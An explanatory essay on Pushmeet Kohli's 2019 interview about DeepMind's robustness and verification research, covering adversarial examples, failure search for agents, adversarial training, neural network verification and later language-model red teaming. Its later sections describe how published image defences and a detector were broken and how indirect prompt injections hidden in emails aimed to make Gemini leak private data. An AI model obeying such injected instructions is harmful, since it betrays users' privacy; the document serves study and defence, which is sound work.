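# Pushmeet Kohli's 2019 account of DeepMind's robustness and verification program, and what became of it

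## The interview and the program it described

On 3 June 2019, the 80,000 Hours Podcast published Robert Wiblin's interview with Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The podcast covers pressing world problems and careers that might help with them. Kohli ran two teams at DeepMind, including the Robust and Verified group, which worked on making machine learning systems reliable and, where possible, proving that they were.

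*Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) contains the full transcript of the interview. It shows how a leading AI laboratory approached safety, as the person in charge explained it, when nobody knew which parts would work. Two months earlier, his group had published a technical post that ended with a list of research directions the group hoped to see pursued. Readers can now check both against more than seven years of results. Kohli had a reason to present his team favorably, since the show's listeners might apply to join it, but he made few boasts, and the post is fairly specific.

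The robustness program joined Kohli's two early interests, formal methods and optimisation. It used optimisation to apply what software engineers know about testing and proof to neural networks. Kohli became interested in formal methods, which prove facts about programs mathematically, as a computer science undergraduate in India, and he interned with Microsoft Research's formal methods team near Seattle. He then did a doctorate on optimisation in a computer vision group. According to Caltech's *Pushmeet Kohli*, a conference biography, he spent ten years at Microsoft, in Seattle, Cambridge and Bangalore, and finished as director of research in its Cognition group. By the time of the interview he had been at DeepMind for two years. He worked first on robustness there, and the company had more recently put him in charge of a new program applying AI to science, which included work on the structure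 of proteins. Science became the larger part of his career, and Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* lists him as a vice president who leads AI for science and as chief scientist of Google Cloud.

### The sloth and the race car

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes hundreds of millions. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts those numbers to reduce its errors. Kohli described this to Wiblin as a change in how people instruct computers. Programmers used to write out how to do a task, but now they provide the correct outputs for a sample of inputs, and the computer learns how to produce them. The sample never covers every case, so Kohli called it a "partial specification", and someone still has to check whether the network learned the intended rule or memorised the sample.

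*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, the group's post (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), describes an image classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern of noise, calculated to mislead the classifier, that changed no pixel by more than 0.0078. The classifier labelled the new image a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in this research, 0.0078 is 2/255, or two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness in an ordinary image file. The two images look the same to a person, and the classifier's confidence does not indicate the error.

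The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which is also the source of the example Kohli used in the interview, a school bus that a network misclassifies as an ostrich. They posed the search for such inputs as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, the task is to find the smallest change $r$ for which $f(x+r)=l$, while every pixel stays within its legal range.

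Their results on handwritten digits show how different such a change is from random noise. When they added random noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Noise about a sixteenth as strong, but computed to fool a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

So a network can have good average-case performance and terrible worst-case performance. The standard practice in machine learning is to train on one set of examples, test on another and report the share of right answers, which measures the average case. Robustness means acceptable behaviour on the worst inputs in a stated set. For the sloth, one can write the requirement down:

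$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)\quad\text{for every change }\delta\text{ with }|\delta_i|\le 0.0078\text{ at each pixel } i.$$

A line like this is a specification, a statement of what a system should do. In its most exact form, it is a relation that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs. Kohli and colleagues borrowed a definition from programming and called any behaviour that departs from the specification a bug. The race car is a bug by this definition, however high the classifier's test score. Their other examples of specifications were safety constraints that rule out catastrophic failures and a requirement that predictions obey the laws of physics.

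Kohli argued that robustness matters even when nobody is attacking a system, because ordinary conditions will expose a defect if an adversary doesn't. A failure that occurs on one input in a million will probably never appear in a test of ten thousand images, but a system with millions of users will encounter it every day. He also thought that people read too much into test results because they are used to testing each other. An interviewer can judge a candidate from a few questions because humans think in roughly similar ways. Judging a bird this way is harder, and with a neural network there is no basis for assuming that it thinks as we do.

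The sloth problem remains. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked models that take in both pictures and text, allowing changes of 4/255 and 8/255 per pixel. Undefended models scored close to zero. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the theoretical result stated in its title for convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images.

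### Where the program fitted at DeepMind

DeepMind had already divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance in the first post on its safety blog, by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind who posts as Vika (2018), announced the blog on 27 September 2018 in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the page for a 2019 workshop at the machine learning conference, defines specification as defining the purpose of the system, robustness as designing the system to withstand disturbances, and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling what the system does before and during its operation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also organised its own introduction to AI safety around these categories.

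The word "specification" means different things in the two texts. In the 2018 division, it refers to the problem of stating the right purpose, for example choosing a goal that a system can't satisfy in some unwanted way. In the work of Kohli's group, someone has already written the specification, and the question is whether the network satisfies it. Most of the group's work therefore belongs under robustness, where the workshop's organisers put both worst-case performance and verification. Kohli kept returning in the interview to the separate question of who writes the specification, and how.

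### Three lines of work

The March 2019 post first appeared as "Towards Robust and Verified AI: Specification Testing, Robust Training, and Formal Verification". DeepMind's site now uses the title about bugs. The old title was a better summary because it named the three things the group did.

Specification testing, or adversarial testing, means searching for the inputs on which a system fails, instead of sampling inputs at random. Kohli compared it to adaptive exams, in which the next question can depend on the last answer, and gave the SAT and the GRE, two American admissions tests, as examples. An examiner who can choose each question based on the previous answers will find a weak spot sooner than one who uses a fixed list. Wiblin suggested that this means taking the worst answer so far and testing further around it. Kohli agreed that this is how it works at a simple level, but added that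 right answers can be informative too. When a car drives correctly from A to B, the examiner still learns something about how it chooses its actions, which helps in picking the next route to try.

Robust training changes what the network learns. Ordinary training reduces mistakes on the examples. Kohli's group wanted training to reduce violations of the specification too because, according to the post, a model can have plenty of data and still break requirements such as robustness or fairness. Kohli described machine learning in general as a "translation service" that turns a description of the behaviour people want into a system that is supposed to behave that way. In those terms, robust training provides a fuller description of the behaviour.

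Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. When a search finds no failure, a better search might still find one, but a proof rules that out. Kohli explained it simply as the group asking a network infinitely many questions at the same time.

Kohli said that all the computation in the universe would not be enough to test every possible input one by one, even for a network that reads the small handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard beginner's data set. A rough count supports his claim. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each can change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, a single image can have as many as $5^{784}$ variants, or about $10^{548}$.

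The solution is to describe the whole set compactly. Kohli gave the example of the room they were sitting in. It contains infinitely many points, but six flat surfaces (four walls, a floor and a ceiling) enclose them all, and six equations describe those surfaces. Wiblin asked whether this meant reducing the number of dimensions. Kohli said no, because the space keeps all its dimensions and only its description gets shorter. The images that differ from the sloth photograph by at most 0.0078 in each pixel form a room of this kind, with two opposite walls for each pixel value, one at the lowest permitted brightness and one at the highest. The group's methods follow this whole set through the network, instead of single images, and work out which answers the network can give.

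### What the group hoped for, and how sure Kohli was

Kohli and colleagues ended the post by naming four directions in which they hoped to see progress, and these are the natural standard for judging what came later.

1. Learned adversaries and verifiers. As AI systems grow more complex, people will find it harder to design tests and proofs that suit them. The group wanted AI to take over part of this work, so that checking could scale along with the systems.
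2. Public tools. Engineers outside the specialist groups should have easy-to-use software that shows how a system might fail before it does widespread harm. This would take some standardisation of the methods.
3. Specifications beyond small image changes. Nearly all the research on adversarial examples had dealt with tiny perturbations, mostly of pictures. The authors thought this an excellent testbed, but they wanted to move on to properties that matter directly in the real world.
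4. Specifications learned from people. Correct behaviour is often hard to state exactly. Future systems would have to start from an incomplete human description and learn the rest from people's feedback on what they do.

The third of these was already under way. In a 2020 talk, *Ensuring safety and consistency in the age of machine learning*, Qin, a member of the group, described a classifier that tells smiling faces from unsmiling ones and should do so regardless of skin tone. It was trained on images in which a generative model had made worst-case changes to skin tone, instead of on images with worst-case noise. The accuracy gap between two groups of people with different skin tones fell from 33% to 3.8%. Qin also said that nobody had yet found a classifier that could completely handle even small perturbations of ordinary images.

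Learning specifications from people drew the sharpest comment at the time. Rohin Shah reviewed the episode in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, under the title *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*. Shah liked the comparison between AI and software, but thought it didn't hold for the long-term risks. Faulty traffic lights can also kill people, but engineers can presumably write down the safety rules for them in full. A very capable AI system's mistakes could do far more harm, and no one can write down the rules for it. Shah granted that Kohli had seen this and had called for research on it. They seemed to disagree about whether it made the problem different in kind from those that software engineers had already faced, and Shah admitted to not knowing why Kohli would think it didn't. If Shah was right, the first three directions could all succeed without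 addressing the hardest part of the problem.

Kohli promised very little. Wiblin asked how confident he was in the methods, and suggested that it was just a matter of improving them. Kohli replied that "if the answer is obvious," then it isn't a good question for DeepMind, and described how the laboratory chooses its problems. He gave no probability or date. Later Wiblin asked whether the poor record of computer security meant that machine learning also faced a slog of a decade or two. Kohli neither accepted nor disputed the figure. He said that people had to take the problem seriously and learn from history, and he saw some grounds for optimism in the simple building blocks of neural networks.

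Kohli was most concrete near the end, when Wiblin asked about approaches the teams had not yet written up. He returned to the infinitely many questions and said, "In simple models it's hard, but you can manage it." He did not yet know what the method would look like for systems that learn to act by trial and error, or for sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of words or symbols into another. His teams were looking into both, and "hopefully we'll find something new."

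## Searching for failures and training against them

Kohli did not yet know how to prove things about systems that learn by trial and error, but his group already had ways of testing them. It had looked for new ones because random testing copes badly with rare failures. Suppose that an agent, a program that takes actions in an environment, fails once in 100,000 episodes on average, where an episode is one complete run, such as a drive around a track. The chance of seeing no failure at all in $n$ random episodes is

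$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{n}\approx e^{-n/100{,}000},$$

which falls to 5% only when $n$ reaches about 300,000. A tester who stops at 10,000 episodes will see a clean record nine times out of ten. Measuring the failure rate costs even more than seeing one failure. An estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about a hundred failures, or ten million episodes.

These numbers are close to a real case in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), a paper from Kohli's group. One agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so a random tester would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Random testing sometimes missed failures even when it used as much computation as the agent's training.

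### Predicting where an agent will fail

One remedy is to train a second network to predict which starting situations will make the agent fail, and to test those first. But the predictor needs examples of failures to learn from, and a good agent rarely fails. The group took the examples from weaker versions of the agent, from early in its training, when it crashed often. The training process had already recorded those crashes, so collecting them took no extra work. The tester then draws many possible starting situations, runs the predictor on each, and simulates only the ones with the highest predicted risk. This saves a lot of computation because running the predictor takes far less than simulating an episode.

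The group tested the predictor on simulated driving and on a simulated humanoid that had to move without falling. It compared the predictor with random testing and with a simpler method that replayed situations in which the agent had failed during training. Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the predictor to find failures on one task and 3,100 times as many on the other. Kohli and colleagues said a search lasting minutes could find failures that would otherwise have taken days to appear or that testers would have missed altogether.

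A tester who picks only hard cases will see far more failures than a user would. The paper corrects for this with a standard technique from the statistics of rare events. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that situation $x$ occurs in normal use and $Q(x)$ the probability that the tester picks it. If $c_i$ is 1 when the agent fails in the $i$-th test and 0 when it doesn't, the estimated failure rate is

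$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,c_i .$$

If the tester picks a situation fifty times as often as it would normally occur, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is right on average even when the predictor is poor, as long as the tester has some chance of picking every situation that could cause a failure. But a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier, so the tester has to run more episodes.

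The search for failures has no such protection. It depends on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in similar situations. If training removes the early weaknesses but introduces a new one, the predictor has no examples of the new weakness and may steer the tester away from it.

The group's other method searched directly, without a predictor, for situations in which the agent earned the least reward, by trying variants and keeping the worst ones. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues applied it to agents that had to find a goal in a three-dimensional maze from a first-person view. The agents were as good as humans on average, but by searching over wall layouts, the researchers found mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple. Kohli and colleagues added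 that many of the walls in such a maze could be removed without making it easier for the agent.

The maze failures also transferred between agents, even those with quite different architectures, so the cause was probably something the agents shared, such as the kinds of maze they had trained on. The maze result is the most informative of the early ones because the simple maze, unlike the sloth photograph, was an ordinary input that nobody had tampered with.

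### Weak attacks and strong attacks

A search may find no failures simply because it was a poor search. Researchers call an attack weak if it misses many of the inputs on which a model fails, and strong if it finds most of them. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true adversarial accuracy, and a weak attack can make the measurement much too high. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between measured and true risk "obscurity". A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses.

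Most attacks on images follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases the model's error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any adversarial examples. For example, compressing each image as a JPEG before classifying it involves rounding, which leaves no usable gradient. Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradient. It makes small random changes to the image in opposite directions, compares the results, and uses many such pairs to work out how to change the image.

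They tested four published defences and adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst inputs a search can find at each step. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
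| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDefend: a generative model moves each image closer to typical images | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 10% or less |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | 1% or less |
| High-level guided denoiser: a network cleans each image first | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | no lower |

The denoiser had won a competition for defences, where it held up against more than a hundred attacks whose designers didn't know which defence they would face. Uesato and colleagues broke it with existing techniques, by treating the denoiser and the classifier as one network and following the gradient through both. They also tested a detector meant to flag adversarial examples as improbable images. It caught 99.7% of the examples made without knowledge of the detector and none of those made to evade it.

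Adversarial training was the exception. The gradient-free attack was weaker than the ordinary gradient attack, leaving the model at 51% accuracy, and on only 0.2% of images it succeeded after the gradient attack had failed. This second, quite different search had found almost no new failures, though a better attack could still exist.

The other results fitted a wider pattern. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that "most papers that propose defenses are quickly shown to be incorrect", and attributed much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security.

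### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, drawn from the data $\mathcal D$. The set $S$ contains the allowed changes $\delta$, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than 8/255. The network's output for the altered image is $f(x+\delta;\theta)$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong that output is. The inner maximum picks the most damaging allowed change for each image, the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over images, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimize that average. Ordinary training has the same form without the inner maximum.

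Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training uses an approximate search. The search starts from a random change in $S$, takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves back into $S$ if the step has left it, and repeats. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) used ten steps of 2/255. The altered input that the search finds goes into the training data, the weights change, and the search begins again on the changed network. A ten-step search slows training because it adds roughly ten more passes through the network to every update.

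The approximation brings back the problem of weak attacks, because a network can learn to defeat the search used in training without becoming robust. Asked about this at her 2020 talk, Qin said that the tests have to be more rigorous than the training procedure. For example, in the study by Gowal and colleagues, which Qin and Kohli co-wrote, one network trained with a variant of the method scored 71.08% against a 20-step gradient attack and 60.63% against a stronger set of attacks.

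In that study, the group tested the limits of adversarial training by training more than 150 models and varying one ingredient at a time. Larger networks and averaging the weights over the course of training both helped. Extra unlabelled images also helped, and 500,000 worked better than 200,000, but a million worked slightly worse, probably because the additional images were less relevant to CIFAR-10's ten classes. The best combination raised accuracy under attack on that dataset from the previous record of 59.53% to 65.88% with extra images, and from 53.74% to 57.20% without them. The researchers described the gains as an accumulation of small factors and thought that further progress might need fundamentally new techniques.

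### Image robustness since 2020

No new technique has since produced a large jump in robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed in four categories. The best of them on CIFAR-10, at the same limit of 8/255, classified 75.28% of attacked images correctly. This is less than ten points above the group's 2020 result, and the newest entries in that category date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first, at 73.71%. On either ranking, about a quarter of attacks on the best model still succeed, even though CIFAR-10 contains only tiny pictures in ten classes.

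Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel's leading model was right on 93.6% of them, while the best undefended model reached 99.5%, so the robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. A company with many users and few attackers might reasonably choose an undefended model.

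Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the model with 73.71% for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), a study of whether more computation would solve the problem. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of artificial images, and fitted curves that predict robustness from model size and the quantity and quality of the data. Their record model was trained on 300 million distinct artificial images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's own training set. The curves flatten near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

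The researchers' best model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then tried to classify those 2,629, and the people often failed too. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, the people's average score would have been 90.46%, close to the level at which the curves flatten. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or had produced a convincing picture of something else. Without those images, the model's score rises to 79.49%.

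Three raters from the laboratory that ran the study are a small sample, and the attacks had targeted the network, not the raters. Even so, the study exposes a flaw in the specification that the field had used for a decade. The specification assumes that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel can alter what a picture shows. For tiny pictures and a fairly robust network, this is sometimes false, and a model's sensible answer can then count as an error. Most of the remaining gap is still real, since the model also scores well below people on the valid images.

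### From pixels to language

The pixel limit is mostly irrelevant to language models. Text has no equivalent of 8/255, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite can preserve it. The learned adversary was the more useful idea to carry over from 2018.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and people had mostly done it by hand. In their experiment, one language model wrote test questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of the answers as offensive. The team tried several ways of producing the questions, from a plain request to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the first model whenever the chatbot gave an offensive reply. Such rewards make the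 questions more effective but less varied, because the model can keep earning them by exploiting the same weakness.

The classifier decided whether each answer was bad, a step that was hardly needed in the image work. A picture of a sloth with faint noise added still shows a sloth, so a changed label automatically counts as a failure. Open-ended text has to be judged, and the search will miss any bad answer that the classifier misses.

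Google DeepMind's 2025 report, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, dealt with an attack whose success is easier to judge. Gemini, Google's main family of models, can read a user's emails and documents and act on them. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in this material to get the model to follow them instead of the user's. The tests checked whether hidden text could make the model send private information to an attacker, which either happens or doesn't. Automated attacks ran continuously against successive versions of Gemini, adapting their wording to the model's behaviour.

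As in 2018, several defences looked good against a fixed collection of attacks but lost much of their effect when the attacks could adapt. Google DeepMind also trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that the automated search had found, a form of adversarial training that searches over text instead of pixels. This made the attacks succeed less often but did not eliminate them. The report also warned that more capable models are not automatically more secure.

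The first direction in the 2019 post, using AI to test AI, has largely come about, since Google DeepMind now routinely tests its main product this way. However, a valuable part of the 2018 method, the corrected failure rate, was not carried over. It requires $P(x)$, the probability of each situation in normal use, and nobody knows that distribution for the messages an attacker might write. The share of attacks that succeed describes only one search against one model, and a better search could raise it.

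The third direction, moving beyond small changes to images, has also come about, though mostly because the products changed. Hidden instructions in an email are much more like the simple mazes than the noisy sloth, because the input is ordinary in form and the harm comes from what the system does with it. Malik and colleagues found that pixel attacks still work on undefended models that accept pictures, but an attacker who can write to the model in plain language doesn't need to keep pixel changes within 8/255.

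## Proving a property, and stating which property to prove

An attack that finds no failure may have missed one. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example with a handwritten eight in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked a small network with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst change they found. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two. Only a proof can exclude such cases, and the simplest method Kohli's group used to get one was interval bound propagation.

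### Interval bounds on a small network

Interval bound propagation passes a lower and an upper bound for each value through a network, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, $x_1=1.0$ and $x_2=0.5$, each of which may move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The network computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2+0.3,$$

where ReLU, a very common building block, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The network's answer is right when $y$ is positive.

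The first input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6. So $h_1$ is at least $0.9-0.6=0.3$ and at most $1.1-0.4=0.7$, and the same calculation gives the same bounds for $h_2$. The lowest $y$ that these intervals allow is $0.3-0.7+0.3=-0.1$. Since this is negative, the method does not prove the property.

The property still holds. Neither ReLU receives a negative number, so $x_1$ cancels out and $y=1.3-2x_2$, which never falls below 0.1. The method cannot show this because it treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent. $h_1$ reaches its minimum only when $x_1=0.9$, but $h_2$ reaches its maximum only when $x_1=1.1$.

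If each input may move by only 0.05, both hidden values lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The method then gives $y\ge 0.1$, and the proof succeeds. Researchers call such a method sound because its proofs are always right, and incomplete because it fails to prove some true properties.

A complete verifier settles every question if it has enough time, usually by splitting a problem it can't solve into smaller ones. In the example, it could cut the range of $x_1$ into four equal pieces and bound each one separately. Every piece gives $y\ge 0.05$, which proves the property for the original movement of 0.1. But cutting the range of every pixel in an MNIST digit into four would produce $4^{784}$ pieces, so practical verifiers choose their cuts carefully, and often split on whether a particular ReLU is on or off. Even so, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor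 Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and the work can grow exponentially in the worst case.

### Tighter bounds, or networks that suit loose ones

One answer to loose bounds is to calculate better ones. Kohli and colleagues outlined a method that Dvijotham and others in the group had published in 2018. It looks for the largest possible violation of the specification and bounds it with duality, a technique from optimisation. In the small example, the hidden values may take any values in their intervals, but the method charges a price, $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$, for any mismatch with the inputs:

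$$y\;\ge\;\min_{x,\,h}\Big[h_1-h_2+0.3+\lambda_1\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-h_1\big)+\lambda_2\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)-h_2\big)\Big].$$

In the real network there is no mismatch, so both multiplier terms are zero and this minimum can't exceed the true lowest $y$, whatever the multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are. With both multipliers at zero, the minimum equals the interval bound, $-0.1$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=-1$, the hidden values cancel and the minimum equals the true lowest $y$, 0.1. A verifier can therefore keep adjusting the multipliers and stop at any time with a valid bound. In larger networks, even the best multipliers can leave a gap between the bound and the true lowest $y$, so this method is incomplete too.

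Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds by also tracking the products of pairs of values, which record how the values vary together. It had been limited to small networks because it needed so much memory. Dathathri and colleagues, including Kohli, reduced the memory it needs in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020). They applied it to networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify. The share of images for which they could prove robustness rose from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network.

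The other answer is to keep the loose bounds and train the network to suit them. Gowal and colleagues minimised

$$L=\kappa\,\ell(z,t)+(1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z,t),$$

where $t$ is the correct class, $\ell$ measures error, and $z$ contains the network's scores for each class on the unaltered image. The worst-case scores $\hat z$ combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for all the others. Training starts with $\kappa=1$ and no allowed change to the image. It then gradually lowers $\kappa$ to one half and widens the allowed change. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds, against 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for a rival method of provable training.

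The provable error rate is the share of test images that the network gets wrong or for which the verifier can't exclude an error.

| Data and largest change per pixel | Previous best provable error | Training with interval bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

Gowal and colleagues calculated their figures with a much slower, exact solver. Interval bounds alone gave almost the same result on CIFAR-10, 68.44%, so training had largely removed the looseness in these bounds. This was the group's most surprising finding, because other researchers had thought better proofs needed more elaborate bounds.

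But the training greatly reduces accuracy. On a shrunken version of ImageNet, the provable network got 84% of unaltered images wrong, compared with 49% for an ordinary one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes networks trained with a later, related method that three of Gowal's co-authors helped to develop. Since Gowal's paper, the share of CIFAR-10 images with a proof has risen from 50% to 66% for changes of 2/255, but only from 32.04% to 35.49% for changes of 8/255. The network that reached 35.49% is right on just 57% of unaltered images. The best adversarially trained model withstands attacks of up to 8/255 on about 75% of images, but without any proof.

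### What verifiers can prove now

VNN-COMP is an annual contest for verifiers. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or produce a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. The questions extend well beyond noise in pictures:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller for a quadrotor | 275 | The aircraft remains stable within a given region |
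| Filter for questions put to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set conditions for given ranges of five inputs |
| Planner for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | The plan exceeds physical and safety limits by no more than a tolerance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them leave the label the same |

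α,β-CROWN, a tool from a team led at the University of Illinois, has won the competition every year since 2021. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it settled 2,575 questions that year. In 2026, with more benchmarks, it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. It combines linear bounds, which record how each value depends on the inputs, with the splitting described above. Its developers credit the splitting to a 2018 paper that Kohli co-wrote.

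Public tools with some standardisation, the second direction in the 2019 post, therefore now exist for small networks. Engineers can download several verifiers that share common file formats, and the organisers have published their testing platform. It is less clear how easy the tools are to use. One entrant in 2026 submitted a deliberately simple tool to see how far a non-expert could get with standard techniques. It settled 46% of the main-track questions, but found only 544 proofs.

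The tools also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the thirteen as giving at least one incorrect answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample. The winner is among the eight, with one case. A programmer can make mistakes when implementing a mathematically sound method. The organisers would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is not on that list. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344. The first direction proposed in the 2019 post was to use AI for verification as well as testing. The group had already tried training a second network to choose the dual variables in the dual method. Vibecheck uses AI in a different way, since an AI model wrote an ordinary verifier, which then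 does the proving.

### Size, and Kohli's hope about simple parts

VGGNet-16 is the largest network in the contest, and only 18 of the questions concern it. The chatbot that DeepMind attacked with another language model in 2022 had 280 billion parameters, about 2,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

Another obstacle, besides size, is that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, chooses from 50,257 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are about $4\times10^{37}$ texts of just eight tokens. Text has no equivalent of the box of allowed pixel changes around a photograph, so someone has to describe the relevant set of texts in a compact form before a proof can begin.

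Such work has reached GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the model still predicts the same next token after tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text. At one size of change, the method certified 54% of the samples. Eliminating unsound results required a larger safety margin, which lowered the rate to 40%. The researchers chose the margin by experiment, so the guarantee still depends partly on testing.

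In Wiblin and Harris's transcript, Kohli explains why he expected better. Asking a network infinitely many questions at once is a form of abstract interpretation, a standard technique for analysing software. Neural networks repeat a few simple operations, whereas ordinary programs contain many kinds, each of which needs its own treatment. He also pointed out that although no program can decide for every program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem), engineers have good tools for proving that many useful programs do.

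He was right about the parts, since a few rules cover most of the networks in the contest, which helps explain how two people could build a competitive verifier so quickly. The difficulty comes from the number of parts and how they interact. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried splitting the calculation across two processors to save memory, which meant using interval bounds in some places. This changed the final bounds by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by more than 750 in a six-layer one. Ordinary software is messier, but programmers divide it into functions with stated purposes and can check them one at a time. A trained network doesn't come with such divisions, and Kohli's group had named this lack of structure as a problem in its post.

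### You can only verify what you can specify

When Wiblin asked whether it would be possible to formally verify useful systems, Kohli said a more pertinent question was whether people could specify what they wanted, because "you can only verify what you can specify". Specification worried him more than proof, which he considered very hard but similar to other search and optimisation problems that researchers had solved.

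Kohli's argument starts from the difference between a task and a data set. A network can score well on ImageNet without having solved the task of recognising objects. People explain tasks to each other using concepts they already share. In Kohli's example, a speaker tells a listener that a car has four wheels and can drive itself. When a child goes past with a four-wheeled scooter, the listener calls it a car, so the speaker adds that a car is bigger and that people can sit inside it. This explanation works because both people understand "wheel", "bigger" and "inside", but nobody can assume that a network does. If a concept has an equation, as arithmetic does, a verifier can compare the network with the equation. Kohli saw nothing to compare the network with when a concept has no equation.

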